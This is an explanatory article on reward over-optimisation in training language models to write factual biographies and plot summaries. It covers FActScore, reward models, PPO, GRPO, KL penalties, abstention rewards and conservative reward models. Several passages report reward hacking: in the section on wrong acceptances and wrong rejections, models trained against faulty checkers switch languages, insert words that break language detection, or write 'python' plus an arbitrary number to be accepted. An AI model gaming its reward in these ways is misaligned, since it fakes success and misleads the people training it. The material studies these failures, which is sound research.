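# Reward over-optimisation when language models are trained to write factual long-form text

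## How a model is trained against a learned judge of facts

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can usually write a fluent and mostly correct biography of a famous scientist, but its biography of a minor politician may be just as fluent and contain invented dates, posts and prizes. One way to reduce such errors is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. A second model that judges factual accuracy can supply the scores.

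The learned judge makes mistakes. If it gives a high score to an answer containing a false claim, training makes that claim more likely. Over-optimisation is training that raises the judge's score while the true reward stalls or falls. The true reward is the score an answer would get from a judge that made no mistakes. Nobody has such a judge, so experimenters use one that is stronger than the judge used in training, such as a larger model or one that can look things up. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give "reward hacking" and "reward gaming" as other names for over-optimisation.

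### Why the judge has to be automatic

A program can check a mathematical solution by symbolic computation, and it can test code by running it and checking the output. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no comparably precise check exists for long factual text. Two good biographies of the same person may choose different facts and share hardly a sentence, so comparing an answer with a reference answer is a poor way to judge it.

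People can check the facts, but this is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to check biographies against Wikipedia, at about four dollars per biography. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage alone to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions. Checking one biography per prompt by hand would cost 124,000 dollars at that rate. The labels would also go out of date, because the model's answers change during training.

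### Biographies, plot summaries and factual precision

Biographies are a convenient test because their statements are mostly specific and beyond dispute, Wikipedia covers many people, and the subjects range from the very famous to the nearly unknown. Plot summaries of books and films have much the same advantages. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses both, and takes its questions and reference answers from two existing collections, WikiBios and WikiPlots. Its film and television titles range from *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* to *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series.

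The range matters because accuracy depends heavily on fame. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people and had three commercial systems of the time write about each. For ChatGPT, the share of correct claims fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Accuracy also fell from the beginning of a biography to its end, probably because people write about nationality and profession more often than about the later details of a life, and because one early error leads to others.

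To get such percentages, Min and colleagues needed a unit smaller than the sentence. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed true and false. FActScore therefore works in two steps. First it splits the answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information (the authors call them "atomic facts"). Then it checks each claim against a chosen source, here Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of claims that the source supports:

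factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model asked for a biography of Marie Curie might answer: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1911, and she died in Paris in 1934."

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Curie was a physicist | Yes |
| Curie was a chemist | Yes |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Yes |
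| Curie was born in 1867 | Yes |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Yes |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1911 | No, it was Chemistry |
| Curie died in Paris | No, she died at Passy in the French Alps |
| Curie died in 1934 | Yes |

Six of the eight claims hold, so the factual precision is 0.75. The score depends slightly on how the text is split: if the place and year of death had stayed together as one claim, five of seven would hold, giving 0.71. The measure rests on three assumptions. The first is that every claim has equal weight, so the wrong Nobel Prize lowers the score as much as the wrong place of death. The others are that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps the same two steps and three assumptions.

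Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, which is a more serious limitation. Deleting the two false claims about Curie raises the score to 1.0, as it should, but so does deleting everything except "Marie Curie was a physicist". Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting precision together with the number of claims per answer and the share of questions a model declines, since FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. An answer's detail level is the number of supported claims it contains, which is six in the Curie example.

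Min and colleagues also automated the checking. One language model splits the biography into claims, a search component fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another language model labels each claim true or false. Human checkers put ChatGPT's factual precision at 58.3%. With ChatGPT itself as the checker, adding the passages brought the estimate much closer to that figure, from 90.1% to 65.1%. The closest estimate, 58.7%, came from a much smaller model combined with a second statistical test.

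That last figure is less reassuring for training than it looks. ChatGPT checked individual claims more accurately than the smaller model, but most of its errors were false claims that it marked as supported. The smaller model made errors in both directions, which cancelled out in the average. That is fine for ranking systems, but reinforcement learning uses the score of each separate answer, so an error in one score is not corrected by an opposite error in another.

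Speed is the remaining obstacle. Chen and colleagues report that the original version of VeriScore, a later tool of the same kind, took about two minutes per answer. Kang and colleagues judged FActScore too slow and expensive to call during reinforcement learning. Instead, they used it beforehand to label a set of answers, then trained a faster model to predict the labels.

### Three stages of training

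The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Researchers therefore train it further on prompts paired with good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the model is still trained to predict the next word, but only the words of the answer count towards the training loss. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. For biographies, each pair consists of a request such as "tell me about this person" and an existing reference text.

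Next comes the reward model, a trained model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by removing the final layer of a fine-tuned language model, the part that produces word probabilities, and training the rest to output a score. Their data were human comparisons. If people preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

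where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Such models are far from perfect. In a test with labellers whose choices had played no part in the training, the reward models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time.

For factual work, the labels can be scores for individual answers. Kang and colleagues gave each answer +2 for every true claim and −3 for every false one, so the Curie biography, with six true claims and two false ones, would score 6 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 6. Their reward model then learns to predict that total from the text without access to Wikipedia, so anything it gets right about Curie comes from patterns stored during training.

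In the third stage, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains to write the answers. The policy receives a prompt, writes a complete answer and gets a score from the reward model. A widely used algorithm for updating the policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The advantage is the reward minus that prediction. PPO makes the words of an answer more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. It also limits each update. Once a word has become, say, 20% more probable than it was when the policy wrote the answer, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective, which keeps one batch of scores from changing the policy too much.

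The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function, which is typically as large as the policy. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average reward in place of the value function's prediction. If the policy writes four biographies of Curie whose correct rewards are 2, 9, 6 and 6, the average is 5.75 and the advantages are −3.75, +3.25, +0.25 and +0.25. The original version of GRPO then divides these by the group's standard deviation, but Chen and colleagues omit that step. Training rightly reinforces the second answer most.

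Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the third answer's claim about the Nobel Prize in Literature as true. The answer's score rises from 6 to 11. This is an overestimation, meaning a score above the true reward. The group average becomes 7 and the advantages become −5, +2, +4 and −1, so training reinforces the answer with the invented prize most strongly. The error also reverses an incentive, because leaving out the prize would have raised the answer's score from 6 to 9 under correct scoring but now lowers it from 11 to 9. Kang and colleagues argue on these grounds that overestimates do more harm than underestimates, and they train what they call a conservative reward model to avoid them.

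### The KL penalty and what it leaves alone

Left to itself, the policy could drift into any text that happens to score well, including nonsense. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting model. The training objective is then to maximise, over all policies π,

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of an answer y that the policy writes to prompt x. π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference model would hardly ever write. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate over-optimisation.

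The objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and Lambert both derive. For a single prompt, put both terms under one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) turns those terms into a proper probability distribution, π∗. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π∗). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero. So the optimal policy is π∗ itself:

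π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. PPO and GRPO take a limited number of steps, so they may not reach this optimum.

The formula uses the reward model's score whether or not it is correct. For example, two answers might have the same true reward and be equally likely under the reference model. With β = 0.5, overestimating one of them by one point multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4, which shifts the split between them from 50–50 to 88–12. The factor would be 2.7 with β = 1 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1. The five-point error over Curie's prize also gives a factor of about 22,000 when β = 0.5. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

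A larger β reduces the effect of both errors and real improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty limits the damage from reward-model errors but doesn't correct them, and that a policy should move away from its starting point where the improvement is real. If the reference model already attributes the wrong prize to Curie half the time, the policy needs to diverge very little to make that mistake consistently.

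### Why selection favours errors

It might seem that a judge whose errors are random, as often too high as too low, would do no lasting harm. Selection spoils this. Write the score of an answer as its true reward plus an error, and suppose the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer can then reach a high score by being good or by being lucky with the judge, and neither route is easier than the other. Among answers that score s points above average, the expected error is

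s × (variance of error) ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error) = s/2

On average, half of any gain in score is error.

Suppose the true reward and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of one point. If we keep the highest-scoring of 16 answers, its score will be about 2.5 points above average, but its true reward will be only about 1.25 points above average. The KL-penalised optimum splits the gain in the same proportion. With β = 0.5, the average score rises by four points and the average true reward by two, so the judge, which was unbiased over the original model's answers, overestimates the trained model's answers by an average of two points.

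In this example the true reward still rises, but only half as fast as the score. It could stall or fall for at least two reasons. One is that the answers stop differing in true reward. Suppose all possible answers are equally good, but the reward model overestimates half of them by one point and underestimates the other half by one point. The optimum at β = 0.5 then puts 98% of its probability on the overestimated half, so the average score rises by 0.96 while the true reward stays the same. The other reason is that the errors grow during training. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, while the policy's answers keep changing, and Eisenstein and colleagues observe that this shift makes errors more likely.

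Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score well even on new prompts, because it has become better at producing text that the reward model scores highly. Lambert connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Training on more prompts would not fix the problem, although a better judge would help.

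The half-and-half split depends on the two variances being equal, and for biographies they probably are not. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true reward, nine tenths of the gain is error. A ratio like this is likely for obscure subjects. The policy has few true claims to add, so its answers differ little in true reward, while a reward model working from memory has almost no information to score them with.

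## What a reward model predicts about facts it does not know

A reward model that works from memory has to score a biography even when the person it describes hardly appears in the model's training text. Kang and colleagues investigated what that score depends on. Before turning to biographies, they used short questions, where each answer is either right or wrong and the experimenter can chart the full range of a model's replies. They found that fine-tuned models err on these questions in a predictable direction, set by the fine-tuning examples that required knowledge the pretrained model lacked.

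### The fallback guess

Fine-tuning lowers a loss added up over many examples. If the pretrained model already links Marie Curie with Warsaw, training can build on that link. For an unfamiliar input there is little to build on, and memorising each answer separately is hard. A cheaper way to lower the loss is to give one and the same distribution of replies to all the unfamiliar examples, whichever distribution suits them best on average. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and write it as

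P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the examples (xᵢ, sᵢ) in D_unf

Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, xᵢ is a question, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the supervision for the reply, which is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. P(y) does not depend on xᵢ, so the guess is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that models learn P_unf for the unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning and use it again for unfamiliar questions later.

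The shape of the guess depends on the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, let q(y) be the share of unfamiliar examples with target answer y. The average loss of a fixed guess P is

−Σ q(y) log P(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

where H(q), the entropy of the labels, does not depend on P. The minimum is at P = q, so the best blind guess copies the mix of labels. If half the unfamiliar questions have the answer B and half have C, guessing B and C equally often costs log 2, or 0.69 per question, against 1.39 for spreading the guess over four letters.

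In reinforcement learning, the average reward of a fixed guess is a weighted average of the rewards of the possible replies, so the best guess puts all its weight on the reply with the highest average reward, or splits it in any way among replies that tie for the highest. For a reward model that classifies answers as correct or incorrect, the best constant prediction is the share of unfamiliar training examples labelled correct.

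Earlier research had found similar behaviour in neural networks without pretraining, whose predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. Kang and colleagues point out that this constant reflects the whole training set, whereas the prediction a pretrained model falls back on reflects only the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. An experimenter can therefore change that prediction by relabelling only those examples.

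### How they scored unfamiliarity

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and two question sets. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions with four options, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short free-form answers. Before any fine-tuning, Kang and colleagues measured the pretrained model's performance on both sets by showing it a few worked examples followed by each question.

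For MMLU, the unfamiliarity score was the negative log-likelihood of the correct letter, and training questions scoring above 0.36 counted as unfamiliar. This cut-off is generous, because it corresponds to a probability of about 70% on the correct letter, whereas uniform guessing would give 25% and a score of 1.39. The unfamiliar set therefore includes questions on which the pretrained model gave the correct letter a fairly high probability, as well as questions on which it was confidently wrong rather than unsure. For TriviaQA, the score was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples, and questions with seven or more counted as unfamiliar.

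The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the two sets hardly differed in style, but they did differ in how much the pretrained model knew about them.

### "I don't know" has to be in the right place

In the supervised test on MMLU, one model was trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. A second model's training data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split across the four letters and the second's approached half B and half C, which matches the formula.

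The TriviaQA version is closer to practical use. Kang and colleagues trained three models:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same proportion of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | "I don't know" about equally often at every level |

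The control with random labels shows that seeing many examples of caution is not enough to make a model cautious about facts it does not know. The labels have to match the gaps in the model's own knowledge, so a dataset built around what one model does not know may suit another model badly.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, report a similar contrast on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong, a much stricter test of ignorance than seven out of 12. Without access to documents, the original model answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% incorrectly, averaged over four benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the true answers raised the share of wrong answers to 75.2%. Fine-tuning on the relabelled data instead reduced it to 33.5%, but also reduced the share of correct answers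 to 19.9%.

The new fallback can also spread to questions the model could previously answer. Wei and colleagues gave their models GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the factual questions used in training. The original model solved 83.0% of them. The model fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. It presumably still knew arithmetic, so the unusual form of the questions was probably enough to trigger the fallback. The tests on MMLU and TriviaQA could not have revealed this, because their questions resembled the training questions.

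### What abstaining has to cost

For reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for abstaining. On MMLU the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E, and on TriviaQA by replying "I don't know". A random guess among four options then earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

Guessing is a better policy than abstaining when the reward for abstaining is −3, but a worse one when it is 0. The trained models' behaviour matched this on unfamiliar questions, where the −3 version increasingly guessed and the 0 version increasingly abstained. Both still favoured the correct answer on familiar questions.

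More generally, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only above p = 0.6 if abstention scores 0, but at any p above 0 if abstention scores −3. A blind guess on TriviaQA has a tiny chance of being right because the questions offer no options to choose from, yet the models trained with abstention at −3 guessed there too.

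In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the abstention reward in finer steps. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an added option. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a blind guess among the four original options averages −0.5. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2.

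| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The figures are percentages of a test set of only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, the same as the expected reward for a blind guess, neither model abstained. When it was 0.3, Granite abstained on everything. Before training, Granite had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so answering them all would have given an average reward of about −0.06, far below 0.3. Qwen had started at 67.5%, which gives an average reward of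 0.35, and it learned to answer selectively. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were right, but its correct answers fell by nearly 20 percentage points while its wrong answers fell by 22.

Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. When their reward treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B almost stopped saying it, and got 60.3% of questions right and 39.5% wrong. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, the model got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and declined the remaining 24.0%. Raising that reward to +0.5 reduced wrong answers to 15.8%, but also reduced right answers to 50.5%. The difference was largest on a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer. The model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining declined 84.5% of these, while the one trained to treat abstention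 as an error answered nearly all of them wrongly.

The training algorithm was GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of its group. If the policy answers a question once with "I don't know" and once with an invention, and both earn −1, neither is better than average and the update leaves both alone. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5, and training reinforces the abstention and discourages the invention. If the group also includes a correct answer, abstaining is no longer the best reply, and over training the policy abstains less on questions of that sort.

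When abstaining and answering wrongly earn the same reward, the policy learns to guess from questions it sometimes answers correctly. It then carries the habit over to questions it always gets wrong, even though guessing on those earns no more than abstaining.

### A policy has to try abstaining before it can learn to

P_unf describes the best guess, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the policy produces. Jha and colleagues encountered this problem on competition mathematics, where answers are open-ended. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on none and got 34% wrong. GRPO compared eight answers per problem, so at the starting rate only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce.

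Kang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by first using supervised fine-tuning to teach their models to abstain half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning then only had to move the abstentions to the right questions.

When Jha and colleagues added a preparatory stage of their own, labelling a random 30% of questions "I don't know" worked better on the mathematics problems than labelling the questions Granite had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the random version answered 35.0% of problems correctly and 26.0% incorrectly, against 21.3% and 33.7% for the targeted version. But the targeted version was abstaining about 60% of the time after the preparatory stage, twice as often as the random version, and the researchers think it never recovered from this. The TriviaQA finding about random labels, which this result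 seems to contradict, is better evidence about which questions to label, because that experiment held the number of labels equal.

### Reward models default to "correct" or "incorrect"

In their third test, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to read a question with a proposed answer and predict 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. For MMLU, the incorrect answers were wrong letters chosen at random. For TriviaQA, they were written by Llama 2 7B or by GPT-2, an older and much weaker model.

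In the training data for both reward models, half the answers in the familiar examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct for one model and all incorrect for the other. On familiar test questions, both models distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

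Two reward models with the same pretrained knowledge can therefore make opposite mistakes, with one overestimating unfamiliar answers and the other underestimating them. The difference comes entirely from how people labelled the examples the models could not assess. Unlike the random noise in the earlier arithmetic on selection, this error pushes a model's scores for unfamiliar answers in a common direction.

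Errors in a common direction don't change which answer about an obscure person wins if they add the same amount to every answer, but they matter when the reward adds up points per claim. Suppose a reward model has no information about a claim and assigns it a default probability c of being true. With +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, the claim adds 5c − 3 to the expected score. The policy therefore gains expected reward from each further invention if the default is above 0.6, and loses it if the default is below 0.6. The two defaults tested, 1 and 0, are the extremes. A real dataset would usually mix correct and incorrect unfamiliar examples, so the predicted default lies in between, but this experiment did not check that. The conservative reward model that Kang and colleagues later used for biographies and plots relies on lowering the default.

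Their replication with Mistral 7B showed the same pattern but covered only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The short-answer evidence about reward models therefore comes only from Llama 2 7B.

### Partly familiar questions

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains behaviour on entirely unfamiliar inputs, while many real questions are partly familiar. A model may have learned a minor politician's country and party but not the year of birth. P_unf does not specify how much weight the fallback should get in such a case. Their charts show a gradual shift as unfamiliarity rises, which suggests that the fallback does not take effect all at once.

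To use a default for unfamiliar subjects, a reward model must have some internal signal of whether a subject appeared in its training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found evidence of such a signal in models trained on synthetic biographies. The models made overconfident predictions about people who were absent from the training data, but they put still more probability on their top prediction for people they had seen. Because the signal is imperfect, a reward model will sometimes apply its default to a person it has learned about, and sometimes treat an unfamiliar person as familiar.

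### Fine-tuning on new facts can damage old ones

The fallback hypothesis concerns questions a model could not answer to begin with. Training on unfamiliar examples can also affect its answers to questions it could already answer. Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that models learn such examples slowly and, as they learn them, make more errors about facts they previously knew.

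Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions in which one attribute, such as the university, was asked about only for the 1,000 people it hadn't learned about. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model had learned about. It fell much less when some of the university questions were about known people, but without those questions the drop was severe even when there were few unknown examples.

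This fits the idea of a blind guess rather well. If no training question about universities concerns a known person, linking names to remembered universities never helps to lower the loss. Dang and colleagues found that the weight the model's attention layers give to the person's name declined along with accuracy. Keeping those layers close to their original outputs reduced the damage, which suggests that the decline is part of the cause. Ending the training with a small batch of known facts also reduced the damage, and worked better than mixing the same facts in with the rest.

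But the hypothesis does not fully explain their results, because the model also guessed about people it did know about. The guessing spread mainly through similar wording. Performance dropped by 25.6% on the reasoning tasks that had contained unknown facts, by 17 to 19% on variants with similar wording, and by only 6 to 7% on variants with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same.

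Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm simply by teaching a model to answer regardless of what it knows. If so, the harm should not depend on what the new facts look like. They taught a Qwen model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real names, and others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places that the model had known fell by 39 percentage points for the city-like names and by at most four for the identifiers. Names that were somewhat city-like caused intermediate harm. They propose that storing a fact about Bergadena interferes with the stored fact about Milan because the model represents the two names in similar ways.

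This is good evidence about forgetting, but it is a weak test of the fallback guess. Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Their models also memorised every new fact, after which a blind guess would no longer lower the loss on those examples. Random identifiers look so unlike cities that a habit of guessing identifiers might never carry over to Milan. Both mechanisms could well operate, with guessing early in training and interference once the model begins to memorise the new facts. Neither group trained a reward model, so it remains untested whether labels about obscure people also erode a judge's knowledge of famous ones.

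Strong associations can also cause factual errors, even about familiar people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions, each of which described a scientist in terms that fitted two people and added a fact that ruled one of them out. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Many of these errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In the researchers' illustration, a description that explicitly excludes the discoverer of special relativity may still lead a model to answer Einstein because the association is so strong. A reward model could make the same kind of mistake about a famous physicist, and lowering its default for unfamiliar people would not prevent it.

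## Biographies and plot summaries with a conservative reward model

If a model cannot answer a trivia question, "I don't know" is a suitable training target. Biographies are harder because the model can usually get part of the answer right. A good target would include only the facts that this particular model can state correctly, and someone would have to write one for each biography. Kang and colleagues considered such targets too expensive to collect, so they used reinforcement learning, where the reward model only has to score the policy's output.

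The main experiment compares two reward models on biographies and plot summaries. One was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, and the other on answers written by Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model on which the policy and both reward models are based. The policy trained with the second reward model, called conservative, made far fewer false claims. The proposed explanation is that the conservative model avoided overestimating rewards, which is plausible, although the two reward models also differed in other ways.

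### Which errors change what the policy writes

If a true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, a claim is worth stating only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Suppose the policy is writing about the mayor of a small town in the 1920s and could name her university. Its guess has a 20% chance of being right, but the reward model estimates the chance at 70%.

True expected reward: 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2

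Predicted reward: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5

Leaving the university out earns 0, so correct scoring would teach the policy to omit it, but this reward model teaches the policy to include it. If the policy initially names a university half the time, it would name one 73% of the time at the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.5, compared with less than 2% under correct scoring.

Underestimating the same claim would do no harm, because the policy would still leave the university out if the reward model put the chance at 0 instead of 0.2. Underestimates matter when a claim deserves to be stated. If the reward model gave a 50% chance to a fact about Marie Curie that is certainly true, the answer would lose 2 points. Both kinds of error can therefore do harm, but overestimates matter more for obscure people. Most of what a policy could add about them has less than a 60% chance of being true, and only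 an overestimate can make adding such a claim raise the reward. ChatGPT's factual precision on the least-mentioned people was far below 60%.

A more general argument comes from Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. They studied decision-makers who pick whatever scores highest on an imperfect estimate. Let t(y) be the true reward of answer y and r(y) its score. Call the truly best answer y_best and the highest-scoring answer y_top. Then

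t(y_best) − t(y_top) ≤ min over y of [t(y_best) − r(y)] + max over y of [r(y) − t(y)]

The bound follows because the chosen answer scores at least as high as any other answer, and its score exceeds its true reward by at most the largest overestimate.

The first term is small as long as one good answer gets a decent score, but the second is small only if no answer is heavily overrated. For example, three of 100 possible biographies of the mayor might be short and accurate, with a true reward of 4, while the other 97 contain inventions and have a true reward of −10. Underestimating two of the good ones does no harm, because the third still has the highest score. Overestimating a single bad one by 15 points raises its score to 5, so it is chosen instead and the true reward falls by 14 points. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks are like this, with many bad options and only a few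 good ones.

This is a worst-case bound for choosing among all possible answers. A policy in training is rewarded only for answers it produces, so a rare answer that the reward model overestimates may never matter, but invented universities and birth years are not rare.

Buckman and colleagues also compare two ways of being pessimistic. One subtracts more from the estimate where the data are less informative, and the other penalises any departure from the behaviour that produced the data. The KL penalty resembles the second, whereas a conservative reward model is meant to discourage only claims it cannot assess. Both kinds of pessimism have the drawback of adding underestimates, and in general the best amount lies between none and the maximum.

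### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test of the asymmetry, because a program can compute the true reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added deliberate errors to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and reached about the usual accuracy, but later. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language-detection software.

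Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. In one run, the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off too low. In another, it accepted anything containing "python", and the models learned to write something like Python code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

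The damage depended largely on how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern and whether that pattern tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Rewarding patterns that were common and tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse. Plausible made-up claims about obscure people meet both conditions, so a reward model that consistently scores them too highly ought to be dangerous.

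Egashira and colleagues also describe a case in which wrong rejections do permanent harm. If a checker marks every answer in some domain as wrong, the model gets no useful signal there and cannot improve. A reward model that treated all claims about obscure people as false would have a similar effect, because the policy would learn to drop the true claims along with the false ones.

The evidence is weaker when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on programming tasks that held constant the gap between the checker's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs. The trained model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, so the difference between the two kinds of error was small. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared a small and a larger language model as judges of code. The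 smaller judge missed slightly fewer correct programs but accepted more incorrect ones, and the model trained with it did worse. However, there was only one training run for each judge, and the smaller judge was also less accurate overall. The paper explicitly declines to conclude that wrong acceptances are intrinsically more harmful. Gupta and Joshi think the important question is whether the policy can learn to trigger an error, and this seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

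### The four-step recipe

Kang and colleagues build a conservative reward model as follows:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to write biographies or plot summaries. Showing it a few worked examples can replace this step.
2. Have it answer a set of prompts.
3. Label those answers with their correct rewards.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled answers, starting from the same pretrained model.

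The method for training a conservative reward model relies on the fallback guess, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to treat unfamiliar inputs like the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If most of those unfamiliar examples have low rewards, the reward model should give low scores to other unfamiliar inputs.

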